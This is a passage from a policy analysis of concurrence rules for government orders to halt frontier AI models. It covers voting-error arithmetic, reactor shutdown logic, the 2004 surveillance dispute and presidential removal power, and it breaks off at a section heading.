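Requiring two of three officials to agree makes both mistaken halts and missed halts rarer than relying on a single official, because it adds information from two more judgements while requiring only one more signature.

### How harmful a missed halt has to be

Unanimity produces 86.4 fewer wrongful halts than two of three but 24.3 more missed halts, so it is the worse rule if a missed halt does more than about 3.6 times as much harm as a wrongful one. Compared with a single official, unanimity produces 172.8 fewer wrongful halts but 17.1 more missed ones, so it is worse if a missed halt is more than about 10 times as harmful. Letting any one of three officials order a halt is better than requiring two of three only if a missed halt is more than 128 times as harmful.

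These ratios depend heavily on how many reports are false. If only one report in 100 were real, unanimity would be better than two of three as long as a missed halt was less than 39 times as harmful as a wrongful one. Sah and Stiglitz prove more generally that a committee facing worse proposals should require more agreement. Screening out obvious false alarms before they reach the keyholders would therefore weaken the case for unanimity.

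Figures in the two House bills give a rough guess at the harm ratio. The AI Kill Switch Act's revenue minimum of $500 million a year is about $1.4 million a day. The FRONTIER Act's damage threshold of $1 billion equals about 730 days' revenue for a product earning that minimum, or about seven days' revenue for one earning 100 times as much. On these figures, any one of the three officials should be able to halt the smaller product for a day, but halting the larger one for a day should take two. Halting the larger product for a week would cost about as much as a catastrophe at that threshold, so all three should have to agree.

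Revenue is a poor measure of harm because it leaves out customers' losses from a wrongful halt and any deaths that a missed halt might cause. A catastrophe could also cost far more than $1 billion. The comparison still shows that the best threshold depends on how long a mistaken halt would last.

### Officials who copy one another

Officials may not judge independently, for example because they all rely on the same briefing. Suppose that on half of the reports, chosen at random, the second and third officials copy the first, and on the rest all three judge independently. The chance of a halt is then the average of the chance with one official and the chance with three independent officials.

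| Threshold, with copying half the time | Chance of a halt, real emergency | Chance of a halt, false alarm | Missed halts per 1,000 reports | Wrongful halts per 1,000 reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two of three | 0.936 | 0.152 | 6.4 | 136.8 |
| Three of three | 0.815 | 0.104 | 18.6 | 93.6 |

When three officials must all agree but copy one another half the time, wrongful halts are 13 times as common as when they judge independently, and the chance that a halt order is justified falls from 91 per cent to 47 per cent. They order as many wrongful halts as three independent officials under a two-of-three rule, and they miss nearly seven times as many real emergencies.

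Copying halves both the wrongful halts that unanimity prevents and the missed halts that it adds, so the break-even ratios stay at 3.6 and 10. In this example, copying halves the difference between the two rules but does not change which one is better.

Copying also limits what Congress could gain by appointing more keyholders. If four of five independent officials had to agree, they would approve a halt in 0.919 of real emergencies and 0.007 of false alarms, which is better than three of three on both counts. If the five copied half the time, they would approve a halt in 0.103 of false alarms, almost the same as three of three with copying. However many officials Congress added, the share of false alarms approved could not fall below 0.1, because a single official's judgement would still settle half of the reports.

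*When Consensus Acquits*, an undated paper on collective verdicts, argues that a unanimous verdict is suspect when somebody may have gained control of the judges. It cites the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, as having acquitted a defendant when every judge voted to convict. Blocking an AI halt because the vote was unanimous would be a bad rule, since an obvious emergency would also produce a unanimous vote. A better precaution is to check whether the officials had separate evidence.

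### Two-of-three voting in reactor shutdown systems

Nuclear engineers face a similar choice when they design the systems that shut down a reactor automatically. *Nuclear Safety and Reliability* (Meneley, 2003), a set of course notes, describes the two shutdown systems in each CANDU reactor, a Canadian design. One drops rods into the core, and the other injects a liquid that absorbs neutrons. Each system has three channels of sensors and shuts down the reactor when any two channels detect a problem.

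The designers had to ensure that each system was unavailable no more than one time in 1,000 and caused less than one unnecessary shutdown a year, since the plant loses electricity production during each shutdown. Meneley acknowledges that letting any one channel trip the reactor would make a needed shutdown more reliable. Engineers accept requiring two of three channels to agree as a compromise to avoid unnecessary shutdowns.

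Unnecessary shutdowns may also reduce safety. Choi and Jiang, engineers at the University of Western Ontario, built a model of the first CANDU shutdown system in which both unnecessary trips and failed channels add to the risk of core damage. The AI equivalent is a halt that takes a defensive tool from people using it to stop attacks, as happened in June 2026.

Where possible, CANDU designers also make a broken part count as a "vote" for shutdown. While technicians test one channel, they set it to the tripped position, and either of the other two can then shut down the reactor. A halt law with deemed approval would likewise count an official whom nobody could reach as a yes. In the worked example, this changes the requirement from two of three to one of two, so the remaining officials approve a halt in 0.99 of real emergencies but also in 0.36 of false alarms. If the absence counts as a no,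 both remaining officials must agree, and the figures become 0.81 and 0.04. An official who signs every request has the same effect as one whose absence counts as a yes.

Some older CANDU units required two channels to detect the same problem, such as high pressure, before one of the shutdown systems would act. This reduced unnecessary shutdowns but made the system less likely to act when it should. Because modern equipment raised few false alarms, designers later let any two channels trigger a shutdown, even for different reasons. A statute could likewise require agencies to find the same danger jointly, as the older units did, or only to agree to the halt order.

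Several parts of a redundant system can fail from a single cause, much as several officials can make the same error by copying. Engineers call this common-cause failure. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Westinghouse Reactor Protection System Executive Summary*, which covers American reactors between 1984 and 1995, estimates that the automatic shutdown system would fail about 2.2 times in every 100,000 demands. It attributes about 95 per cent of that risk to failures that disable several parts together. The largest contributor was the failure of a pair of electronic cards, one in each half of the system. In 1989, maintenance work disabled both cards at one plant while the reactor was already off. In the worked example with copying, a similar share of the wrongful halts under unanimity, 90 of 93.6, occur when officials copy.

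Allowing an operator to shut down the reactor by hand cut the estimated risk by about 75 per cent, mainly because the manual signal bypasses those cards. This suggests that under a halt law, one keyholder with a separate source of evidence could add more protection than several who read the same briefing. The NRC's risk handbook also lists routine defences against shared failures, including separating redundant equipment and using different maintenance staff. Giving each keyholder a different team of analysts would serve the same purpose.

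The comparison between sensors and officials has limits. Technicians can test a sensor repeatedly against known conditions, but officials would face few real emergencies, and exercises are an imperfect substitute. An official might also vote differently because they expect the other two to disagree, which a sensor cannot do.

### Why unanimity can distort votes

Officials can vote differently when they think about when their own votes will matter. In *Convicting the Innocent*, Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) modelled jurors who reason this way. They showed that a unanimity rule can make both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals likely, and that adding jurors can increase the chance of convicting an innocent defendant. Many other voting rules, including simple majority, made both errors much less likely in their model.

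In the worked example, the odds that an emergency is real are 1 to 9 before any official has looked at the evidence. Each official's evidence multiplies those odds by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5, if it points to an emergency, and by 0.1/0.8, or 0.125, if it points the other way. An official who has evidence against an emergency, and considers only that evidence, should put the chance of a real emergency at 1.4 per cent.

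Under unanimity, however, that official's vote changes the result only if the other two agree to the halt. If they vote according to their evidence, their agreement raises the chance of a real emergency to 22 per cent, even with the official's own evidence against it. An official who thinks a missed halt is more than 3.6 times as harmful as a wrongful one should therefore agree to the halt despite that evidence. Unanimity becomes worse than two of three at the same ratio.

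Under a two-of-three rule, an official's vote affects the outcome only when the other two disagree. If they do, and the official's own evidence points against an emergency, the chance of a real one is below 1 per cent. The official should then refuse unless a missed halt is more than 128 times as harmful as an unnecessary one.

If all three officials reason strategically under unanimity, each agreement carries less information. Suppose a missed halt is ten times as harmful as a wrongful one. In equilibrium, where no official could improve the expected result by voting differently, officials whose evidence points against a halt still agree to one about 18 per cent of the time. Strategic voting raises the chance of a halt from 0.008 to 0.040 in a false alarm, and from 0.729 to 0.773 in a real emergency. Total harm would still be less than half as large if officials voted honestly and only two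 of the three had to agree.

Sah and Stiglitz reached a more reassuring conclusion about strategic voting, but they compared following the evidence only with doing the opposite of what it suggests. They showed that following it is the better of the two if each member is more likely than not to approve a good project and to reject a bad one. They did not consider approving regardless of the evidence, which is the strategy that causes the problem here.

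Experiments partly support the theory. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* tested groups of three and six people, with and without discussion before the vote. Under unanimity, many participants voted for the equivalent of conviction even when their own information pointed to innocence. This strategic voting weakened unanimity's protection against wrongful convictions, but the groups still convicted fewer innocent defendants under unanimity than under majority rule, contrary to the theory.

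Officials deciding on a halt could differ from these participants in either direction. They can share their evidence before voting, so they have less need to infer it by imagining how others will vote. They also have reputations to protect, and an official who fears blame for one outcome more than the other may vote to avoid it. Sheila Bair's reluctant agreement to the Wachovia rescue shows that a real keyholder can give weight to colleagues' views.

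### Waiting for replies

The threshold also affects how long an order takes. Suppose each official takes an hour on average to reply, independently of the others, and the waits follow an exponential distribution. Then however long an official has already taken, the expected further wait is still an hour.

If a staff member asks three officials in turn and all agree, the average wait is three hours. If the staff member asks all three at once, the first reply arrives after 20 minutes on average, because it could come from any of the three. The second takes another 30 minutes on average and the third another hour, so the average wait for all three is 1 hour 50 minutes. If two replies are enough, the average wait is 50 minutes.

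| Procedure | Average wait | Chance of waiting more than three hours |
|---|---|---|
| One official | 1 hour | 5% |
| Three in turn | 3 hours | 42% |
| Three at once, all needed | 1.83 hours | 14% |
| Three at once, first two needed | 0.83 hours | 0.7% |

If the first two officials to reply disagree, everyone has to wait for the third. In a real emergency, if each official agrees with probability 0.9, the average wait for an order that wins two-of-three approval is exactly one hour, no longer than the wait for a single official.

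Sah and Stiglitz use "hierarchy" for an organisation that asks its members in turn, with each level seeing only the projects that the level below has approved. A hierarchy accepts the same projects as a committee that requires unanimity, but it needs fewer opinions because one refusal ends the process. In the worked example, a hierarchy of three would need an average of 1.4 opinions per report, compared with three for a committee. In a polyarchy, members review a project in turn until one accepts it. If each extra step adds the same delay, an accepted project waits longest in a hierarchy and least in a committee. For AI halts, an hour's delay is likely to matter much more than a few officials' time, so staff should ask everyone at once.

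Asking officials one at a time may also encourage copying. *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting* compared juries that voted in sequence with juries that voted simultaneously. Jurors were generally more likely to vote guilty in sequence, whatever their own information and under both majority and unanimity rules. Wrongful convictions were extremely rare and occurred only with sequential voting. Officials could avoid copying by recording their views before seeing anyone else's.

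People's reply times do not follow the exponential pattern. *The origin of bursts and heavy tails in human dynamics* found that one email user's replies included far more very long waits than that pattern predicts. *Log-normal statistics in e-mail communication patterns* objected that the data did not show whether a message was a reply, and tested a different curve. But *Experiments on Internet Response*, which did time replies to particular messages, also rejected the exponential pattern and found many long waits when people had no formal deadline. An official facing an emergency would presumably answer faster than someone clearing an inbox, but could still be asleep or on a plane.

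Long waits are particularly damaging under unanimity, because the slowest official determines when the order takes effect. Suppose each official replies in 20 minutes nine times out of ten and in seven hours otherwise, so the average is still one hour. A request that needs all three replies then has a 27 per cent chance of taking seven hours, compared with 3 per cent for one that needs only two. These figures assume that the officials' delays are independent. If all three are asleep at once, a two-of-three rule gives much less protection against delay.

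Discussion adds more time. Sah and Stiglitz point out that if each member needs a fixed time to explain what they know, the total time grows in proportion to the number of members when everyone listens at once. It grows much faster when members talk in pairs. At ten minutes per explanation, three officials would need half an hour on a shared call or an hour in pairs. Five would need 50 minutes on a shared call or more than three hours in pairs.

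### Other assumptions that fail

In the calculations, an official's answer is unrelated to how long the official takes to reply, but officials with doubts are likely to be the slowest. Average reply times from undisputed cases would therefore understate the delay in disputed ones.

Officials also differ in ability. Suppose that one of the three recognises a real emergency only 60 per cent of the time, perhaps because their department has no AI specialists. If all three must agree, the chance of a halt in a real emergency falls from 0.729 to 0.486. If only two of the three must agree, it falls from 0.972 to 0.918. Choosing keyholders who understand the evidence therefore matters more under a unanimity rule.

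An official's accuracy may also change with the rule. Someone who knows that two colleagues will review the same report may check it less carefully or agree on weaker evidence. In work that began with *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1984), Sah and Stiglitz had examined how an organisation's structure changes its members' standards, but the later paper treats each member's error rates as fixed. The figures of 0.9 and 0.2 might therefore not hold if the threshold changes.

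Staff may be able to return to the three officials with new evidence after a refusal. If the second judgements are independent of the first, the officials unanimously approve a halt within two attempts in 92.7% of real emergencies and 1.6% of false alarms. A single two-of-three vote would then be better only if a missed halt were more than about 17 times as harmful as a wrongful one. The second judgements would not be fully independent, though, because the same people would be reconsidering much of the same evidence. A second attempt also helps only if the danger develops slowly enough to leave time for it.

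## Whether the requirement prevents abuse

Those calculations assumed officials who were trying to judge correctly. A concurrence requirement also has to work against an official who wants a wrongful halt, perhaps to punish a company or to help its rival. The argument that it would do so has four premises:

1. The abuser cannot get the halt without the other keyholders.
2. At least one of them would refuse.
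3. Nobody can quickly replace the one who refuses.
4. No other law allows the same halt with one signature.

If any premise fails, the requirement may delay or embarrass the abuser but will not stop the halt. A President with a private grudge is harder to stop than a cabinet secretary with one, because the secretary has to persuade colleagues who don't share the grudge, while the President is the superior of every executive branch official whose agreement is required.

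### Getting a halt without the other keyholders

A rule that a company's cheques need two signatures works because the bank won't pay on one. No third party checks a halt order in this way, so the company that receives it has to decide for itself whether the order is valid. Under the FRONTIER Act, each day of disobedience could cost up to $10 million, and anyone who wilfully violated an order could go to prison for up to ten years. The company also could not dispute a final order's validity when the government sued to enforce it, so it would have to bring its own case. If Congress added a concurrence requirement to this bill and a Secretary ignored it, most companies would probably switch the model off before challenging the order.

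Congress could reduce that risk by requiring every keyholder to sign the order itself, and by making a missing signature a complete defence to penalties. The company's lawyers could then see at once whether the order was complete.

An official might pressure a company into withdrawing a model without issuing an order, by threatening to halt the model, cancel contracts or open investigations. A rule requiring several signatures on an order wouldn't apply to these threats. Still, a threat to halt the model is less frightening if the company knows that the official can't carry it out alone.

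### The Justice Department's refusal in March 2004

A well-documented case shows that officials whom the President can dismiss sometimes refuse. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush authorised the National Security Agency (NSA) to intercept some international communications, and to collect other data, without the court orders that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) normally requires. He had to renew the programme periodically, and the Attorney General customarily certified each renewal as lawful, though no statute required it.

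For more than two years this certification restrained nobody. Attorney General John Ashcroft signed the first one on the day he learned of the programme. Until May 2003 he relied on the advice of a single Justice Department lawyer, John Yoo, because the White House tightly limited who could know about it. Ashcroft asked to bring in his deputy and his chief of staff, without success. Michael Hayden, the NSA's director, took Ashcroft's signature as assurance that the programme was lawful. Because Ashcroft knew too little to object, his signature made the programme look better checked than it was.

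The lawyers who took over from Yoo, Patrick Philbin and Jack Goldsmith, found that his memos misdescribed some of the NSA's activities and left out a section of FISA that undercut his argument. But in late 2003 they advised Ashcroft to keep certifying the programme while they wrote a new analysis. By 4 March 2004 Ashcroft and his new deputy, James Comey, agreed that there were legal problems. Ashcroft went into hospital that day, Comey became acting Attorney General, and the programme was due to expire a week later.

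- **9 March:** Vice President Dick Cheney warned Comey that refusing would put thousands of lives at risk. Comey refused anyway, as he later told senators in testimony that Salon's *The hospital room showdown* (2007) reproduces.
- **10 March:** White House Counsel Alberto Gonzales and Chief of Staff Andrew Card took the papers to Ashcroft in intensive care. He described his objections and told them that Comey was now the Attorney General. They left after about five minutes.
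- **11 March:** Bush renewed the programme with Gonzales's certification in place of the Attorney General's.
- **12 March:** Comey, Goldsmith and Robert Mueller, the FBI's director, had all drafted resignation letters. Bush met Comey and Mueller separately and told Mueller to work with Comey on the legal concerns.
- **17 March:** Bush decided to change some activities and end others.
- **26 March:** The NSA stopped collecting internet metadata (records of who contacted whom) in bulk, according to a draft report by its inspector general that emptywheel's *The 2009 Draft NSA IG Report Makes No Mention of One Illegal* (2013) quotes.

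Comey's refusal did not stop the renewal. Only custom required the Attorney General's signature, so the White House was able to find a substitute within two days. Comey accepted the result for the time being. On 12 March he decided not to pull the FBI out, after Goldsmith advised him that the President's reading of the law bound the whole executive branch. The prospect of losing the leaders of the Justice Department and the FBI together probably did more to change Bush's mind than the missing signature did. Comey's speaking to him in person also mattered, since Bush did not seem to have heard the full objections from his staff.

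Those who refused had advantages that a keyholder in an AI emergency might lack. They were lawyers answering a legal question, had studied it for months, and supported one another. An official who has to judge technical evidence overnight will find it easier to defer to whoever claims to understand it. When the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in 2026, the two officials who had to recommend the designation signed after their superior had announced the decision. Nobody knows whether officials more often refuse or go along, because private refusals rarely become public.

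The hospital visit gives another reason to name deputies in a halt statute. Card later said that he and Gonzales had not known Comey was acting Attorney General, although Goldsmith had listed Gonzales as a recipient of a memo on the subject five days before the visit. Naming the deputy in the statute makes it harder for anyone to seek a signature from whichever official is more likely to give it.

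### How quickly a President can replace a refuser

Bush could have dismissed Comey but chose not to. Congress used to be able to protect some officials from such dismissal by giving them fixed terms and letting the President remove them only for stated causes. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ended most of that power.

The main case concerned the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer-protection law. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed its two Democratic members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without alleging any of the causes for removal that the statute required. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court held 6–3 that requiring cause was unconstitutional. Chief Justice John Roberts, quoting Hamilton's Federalist No. 70, reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to one President, so the President must be able to remove at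 will the officials who exercise it on his behalf. The Court overturned *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 precedent that had protected FTC commissioners.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor stressed in her dissent that the Constitution never mentions removal and that early writers disagreed about it. In *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the Congressional Research Service expects the decision to apply to dozens of similar commissions.

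Roberts wrote that an agency exercises executive power when it "executes" a mandate from Congress against private parties. A halt order does that, so his reasoning would almost certainly apply to a new commission on AI halts.

The Court made an exception the same day. In August 2025 Trump had tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, over alleged false statements on mortgage documents. No President had tried to fire a governor before. In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), five justices against four let Cook stay in office while the lawsuit continued. They held that:

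- a President needs a substantial reason to remove a governor, and courts can review it;
- the governor must first receive an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline for doing so;
- a court can keep the governor in office during the case if the removal was probably unlawful.

The majority based the exception on history. The First and Second Banks of the United States, which Congress chartered in 1791 and 1816, also had a good deal of independence from the President. The Court did not decide whether Trump had sufficient cause, and he may try again if he follows the procedure. Semafor's *Supreme Court punts on future Fed firings* quotes a former Treasury official who thought the outcome of a second attempt was uncertain.

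The procedural rules on dismissal matter most to an official whose agreement is required. Under those rules, a President could not lawfully dismiss a Federal Reserve governor on the same night he wanted her agreement. Rebecca Slaughter, a Federal Trade Commission member, had no such protection in practice. The Supreme Court suspended an order that would have reinstated her, then ruled against her 15 months after her dismissal.

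An invented example shows how much dismissal matters. If three keyholders would each independently refuse an abusive order with probability 0.3, the chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.7³, or 66 per cent. If the President replaces every refuser overnight, and each replacement refuses with probability 0.1, the chance that at least one key stays unturned falls to 1 − 0.97³, or 9 per cent. Doubling the number of keyholders to six would raise it only to 17 per cent. These figures overstate how much dismissal weakens the requirement, because each dismissal would hurt a real President politically, as it would have hurt Bush.

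### The three financial keys after the rulings

A receivership under Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act requires the agreement of the Federal Reserve Board, the FDIC's board and the Treasury Secretary. Presidents could always dismiss the Secretary at will. The FDIC makes binding rules and enforces them against private banks, so the President can almost certainly dismiss its directors at will too. The same is true of the commissioners of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which takes the FDIC's place when a broker-dealer fails. Only the Federal Reserve's governors are still protected from dismissal at will.

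If all three keyholders must agree, one protected keyholder is enough to prevent an abuse. Under a two-of-three rule, the Treasury and the FDIC could act over the Federal Reserve's objection. That rule was better against honest mistakes in most of the worked examples, but it is a poor defence against a President who controls two keyholders.

The President might not need to replace anyone. Title II counts only the FDIC directors "then serving", so if the President dismissed two opponents on a board of five, the other three could approve a takeover, provided they still made up a quorum. A fixed number of votes, such as the five that emergency Federal Reserve lending requires, prevents this.

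The Congressional Research Service points out that Congress can still write quorum and supermajority rules. On a board with seats for both parties, a supermajority rule can give the minority a veto, but a President can now dismiss the minority's members. Cleary Gottlieb's *Humphrey's Executor Overturned* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports Sotomayor's warning that bipartisan-seat rules lose their force without removal protection. It adds that many such agencies have only one or two commissioners, all from one party. Strict quorum rules would stop those agencies from approving anything, including a halt in a real emergency.

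### Acting officials

If a key belongs to one official, the President can dismiss that official and look for a temporary successor. The Federal Vacancies Reform Act of 1998 makes one fairly easy to find. When a Senate-confirmed post falls vacant, the first assistant takes over automatically, unless the President chooses a senior official from the same agency or someone the Senate has confirmed for another post. An acting officer usually has all the powers of the office, according to the Congressional Research Service. Lawyers dispute whether the Act applies when the President fires the officer, because its text covers officers who die, resign or are otherwise unable to serve.

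Some posts have their own succession laws. The Secretary of Homeland Security's is one of them, according to an analysis quoted in AlterNet's *Trump is one risky move away from a constitutional crisis*. That Secretary would issue halt orders under the AI Kill Switch Act. Trump has also claimed a power to name acting leaders outside the 1998 Act, as O'Connell (2025) explains in *Can the President Appoint Principal Officers Without the Senate?*. The courts that have ruled on that claim have so far rejected it.

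Acting appointments can also let one person hold two of the offices that must agree. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Failed US Attorney Push to Haunt Future Administrations* lists officials with several jobs, including Secretary of State Marco Rubio, who was also acting national security adviser and acting head of the National Archives. Russell Vought, the White House budget director, also headed the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a post that carries a seat on the FDIC's board. Requiring three offices to agree would provide little protection against abuse if two people held all three.

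Requiring expertise might not prevent abuse either. Lawfare's *Pulte's Appointment Shows Flaws in the Vacancies Act* (2026) explains that a post's statutory qualifications do not bind an acting officer unless the statute expressly extends them. If Congress required one of the officials who must agree to a halt to have technical training in AI, the President could temporarily fill that post with someone who had none. A halt statute could extend the qualifications to acting officers and bar anyone from giving two of the required approvals.

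Vacancies on boards are harder to fill. Courts held in 2025 and 2026 that the Vacancies Act does not allow acting members on several multimember boards, according to a summary on the website Legis1. A President who dismissed a board's members for refusing a halt would therefore have to wait for the Senate to confirm new ones. If the statute also required a fixed number of votes, the dismissals would not help the President get the halt approved. This arrangement is probably the best protection Congress can still give an executive branch official whose agreement is required, though an empty board could not agree to a justified halt either.

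A company could also challenge an order on the ground that an acting official signed it. Brannon (2026), a lawyer at the Congressional Research Service, notes that the Supreme Court approved some acting service in 1898 "under special and temporary conditions", but that constitutional questions about the modern Act remain open.

### Whether an AI body could claim the Federal Reserve's exception

If Congress wanted to give members of an AI safety board the same protection from removal as Federal Reserve governors, the board would need a comparable history. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) suggests that courts may look for founding-era equivalents when they judge other protections, and it is hard to think of an eighteenth-century federal body that resembled an AI regulator.

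Giving the key to the Federal Reserve would probably fail too. In a footnote to *Cook*, the Court declined to suggest that Congress could give the Federal Reserve new regulatory powers "attenuated from monetary policy". *SCOTUS*, a summary by the law firm Jones Day, presents this as a prohibition, which goes further than the footnote does. Even so, a power to halt AI models would be an obvious target for a legal challenge. The Federal Reserve's role in receiverships is safer, because the Court upheld the agency's protection together with its existing enforcement powers.

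The rulings leave two narrower possibilities. Before *Slaughter*, the Court had allowed Congress to protect some "inferior officers", who work under a superior below the President, from removal if they had limited duties and made no policy. The FRONTIER Act's Under Secretary would write regulations and license assessors, so that post fits this rule poorly. An examiner whose only task was to certify that the evidence of danger was genuine would fit better. The Congressional Research Service warns that *Slaughter* has put this older rule in doubt.

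Congress could also create a protected body that only investigates and reports, because the Court accepts that gathering information can assist lawmaking without being an executive act. But if a halt legally required that body's agreement, a court might well treat the body as exercising executive power.

Congress should also plan for losing such a case. Courts usually strike out an invalid removal protection and leave the rest of the law standing. If a statute gave three officials strong halt powers because one of them was independent, the ruling could leave those powers intact with no independent official among the three. Congress could avoid this by providing that the halt power ends, or is limited to short orders, if a court strikes out the protection.

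### Other laws that need only one signature

Section 8(l) of the FRONTIER Act addresses the last premise. It would make the bill's procedure the only way any federal official, including the President, could limit a developer's work with a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. It covers any action with that purpose or effect, so an official could not avoid the procedure by calling a halt a licence condition. No other law could authorise such an action unless it expressly referred to section 8. The developer could sue in the federal district court in Washington over any action taken outside the procedure.

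As introduced, the bill would send every such halt through a procedure that needs only the Commerce Secretary's signature. The clause requiring that procedure would protect companies much better if Congress also required other officials to concur. Without the clause, a concurrence requirement would be weak, because an official who failed to get the others' agreement could try export law or some other statute.

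Even the combination has a large gap, because the clause applies only to actions that officials take at least substantially on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. An honest official who fears a catastrophe would have to use section 8, but one looking for a pretext could cite another ground, such as foreign access or consumer protection. Even if the company proved that the real reason was spite, the clause would not apply, and the company would have to rely on other protections, such as the constitutional ban on retaliation for speech. The company might also struggle to learn which ground the government had relied on, since the Commerce Department did not publish the legal basis for its June 2026 directive.

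Congress could instead require the same agreements for any federal action whose main effect is to take a frontier model off the market, whatever the stated reason. That would close the gap, but ordinary regulators would also need several officials to agree before stopping a model that was, for example, defrauding its users.

The surveillance dispute of 2004 tested a similar clause in FISA, which made the act's own procedures and the ordinary wiretap laws the exclusive means of electronic surveillance within its scope. When Bush renewed the surveillance on 11 March, he asserted that his powers as commander in chief overrode any law to the contrary. That May the Justice Department argued instead that Congress had permitted the surveillance when it authorised military force after the 2001 attacks. In 2008 Congress amended FISA so that only an express authorisation would count as an exception,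 much as section 8(l) would do for AI halts.

No statute can stop a President from claiming constitutional power to ignore it. But the claim would be weaker against an American AI company than against a foreign enemy. In 1952 the Supreme Court rejected President Truman's seizure of the country's steel mills, although he argued that the Korean War made it necessary.

### Judges and Congress as keyholders

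The surest way to stop a President from replacing an official who must agree to a halt is to choose one whom the President cannot dismiss. Federal judges serve for life, and they already approve search warrants before officials can act. A halt statute could require a judge to find that the evidence met the legal test for an emergency. It could not have the judge decide whether a halt was wise, because the Constitution confines federal courts to judicial work. When the Treasury Secretary seeks a receivership under Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act, the judge has 24 hours to rule and reviews only two of the Secretary's findings.

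A judge may approve the request, though. After the NSA stopped its bulk collection of metadata in March 2004, government lawyers immediately began to seek the same authority from the secret court that FISA created, according to the draft report that emptywheel quotes. They obtained it that summer. The court approved under statute a kind of collection that Comey's department would not support on the President's authority alone. This gave the programme a firmer legal basis, but the judge heard only the government's side. For an AI halt, the law could let the company respond before the judge rules, which would delay the halt by some hours.

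Under *INS v. Chadha* (1983), Congress cannot require the agreement of one house or a committee before a halt takes effect. In that case, the House of Representatives had overturned the Attorney General's decision to let Jagdish Chadha, an immigrant, stay in the country. The Supreme Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a bill through both houses and presenting it to the President.

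Congress also cannot require that an official it controls agree to a halt. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the Comptroller General, the head of GAO, decide on spending cuts that the President had to carry out. Congress can remove the Comptroller General, and the Court held that an official whom Congress can remove may not execute the laws. GAO could investigate a halt and report on it, but the order could not depend on GAO's agreement.

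Congress can still pass a law to end a halt, refuse to confirm a proposed keyholder and demand reports. Informal consultation with its leaders is a weak substitute for these powers. On 10 March 2004 the White House briefed eight of them on the surveillance dispute, with nobody from the Justice Department present. Gonzales recorded a consensus that the programme should continue, but three of the leaders, Nancy Pelosi, Jay Rockefeller and Tom Daschle, later denied this.

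### What a dependent keyholder can still do

Supporters of a concurrence requirement can reply that even officials who can be fired at will make abuse harder, because someone has to ask them to agree, and the request creates witnesses. The events of March 2004 are known in detail because Mueller and Goldsmith took notes and Ashcroft's security agents logged who entered the hospital room. A court can also compare dates and signatures with what the law required, as the judge in California did with the papers for Anthropic's designation.

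The record may become public too late to help a company, which could lose its market long before then. Comey testified three years after the refusal, and inspectors general published their findings in 2009. The Justice Department's inspector general released a fuller version, still partly classified, only after The New York Times sued for it.

The public would probably learn of a halt sooner if it affected a model they used. Millions of users would notice if a popular model disappeared, and if a keyholder resigned the same day, reporters would quickly ask why. A halt of a model used only inside the company could stay secret for much longer, so a dependent keyholder would be a weaker safeguard in that case.

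A signature can also help the abuser, as Hayden's reliance on Ashcroft's certificate suggests. The best precaution is to make each official whose agreement is required write down what evidence they saw and when. An official who saw none would have to admit it or lie in an official document, and a careful official would have grounds to ask for more evidence.

### Blocking a halt for a favoured company

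Officials can also abuse a halt power by refusing to use it. An official whose agreement is required might protect a dangerous model because its maker is a political ally, a donor or a possible future employer. No such case is known for AI, but no dedicated halt power exists yet.

Changing the threshold makes one kind of abuse harder and the other easier. If *k* of *n* keyholders must agree, an abuser needs *k* of them to order a halt, while a company needs to win over *n* − *k* + 1 to block one. Raising *k* by one therefore raises the first number by one and lowers the second by one. The last column of the table assumes that the President controls two of three keyholders and that the third is independent.

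| Threshold | Needed to order a halt | Needed to block a halt | What the President can do without the independent keyholder |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of three | 1 | 3 | Order a halt, but not block one |
| Two of three | 2 | 2 | Order a halt or block one |
| Three of three | 3 | 1 | Block a halt, but not order one |

With only one independent keyholder, Congress has to decide whether it is more afraid that a President will order an unjustified halt or block a justified one to shield a favoured company. If all the keyholders must agree, the independent one can stop an unjustified halt, but the President can block a justified one. If any one keyholder can act, the independent one can order a justified halt over the President's objection, but the President can also order an unjustified one. If two of three must agree, the independent keyholder cannot prevent either abuse.

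If the keyholders serve at will, the President can dismiss one who is corruptly blocking a necessary halt and put an acting official in the post. This doesn't help if the President is protecting the company, because nobody else in the executive branch can force a halt.

Section 8(l) would make such a refusal harder to get around. The Secretary "may" issue an order under the FRONTIER Act but does not have to, and if the Secretary did nothing, no other official could restrict the model on the same ground. Courts would be unlikely to step in. Since *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) they have presumed that they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce, and a member of the public who feared a catastrophe might not be able to show the personal injury that a lawsuit requires.

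The bill would also require less of a record when the Secretary refuses a halt than when the Secretary orders one. The Secretary would have to publish final orders and give written reasons for lifting any order, so favouritism at those stages would be visible. But the twice-yearly report to Congress would not have to mention halts that officials proposed and the Secretary turned down. Requiring the Secretary to report those refusals, with the reasons and the name of the company, would not delay an emergency order.

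## How much delay agreement adds in an AI crisis

A keyholder who might refuse an abusive halt must also agree to a justified one, and that takes time. How much this matters depends on how long everything else takes. Between the start of a danger and the end of it, six things have to happen:

1. Detection: someone notices that a model is doing something dangerous.
2. Reporting: that person or company tells the government.
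3. Briefing: staff gather the evidence and explain it to whoever decides.
4. Agreement: each official whose signature the law requires decides whether to give it.
5. Service: the government delivers the order to the company.
6. Compliance: the company's engineers carry it out.

Requiring several officials to agree mainly adds time to the briefing and the decision. Staff have to brief more people, each of whom may ask different questions, and the order cannot take effect until the last official agrees. The requirement does not directly affect how quickly people notice and report the danger or how quickly engineers can switch off a model.

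Two events in the summer of 2026 show how long the other stages can take. Neither involved a rule that several officials must agree, so the best evidence on slow agreement comes from the war in Bosnia.

### The Commerce directive of 12 June 2026

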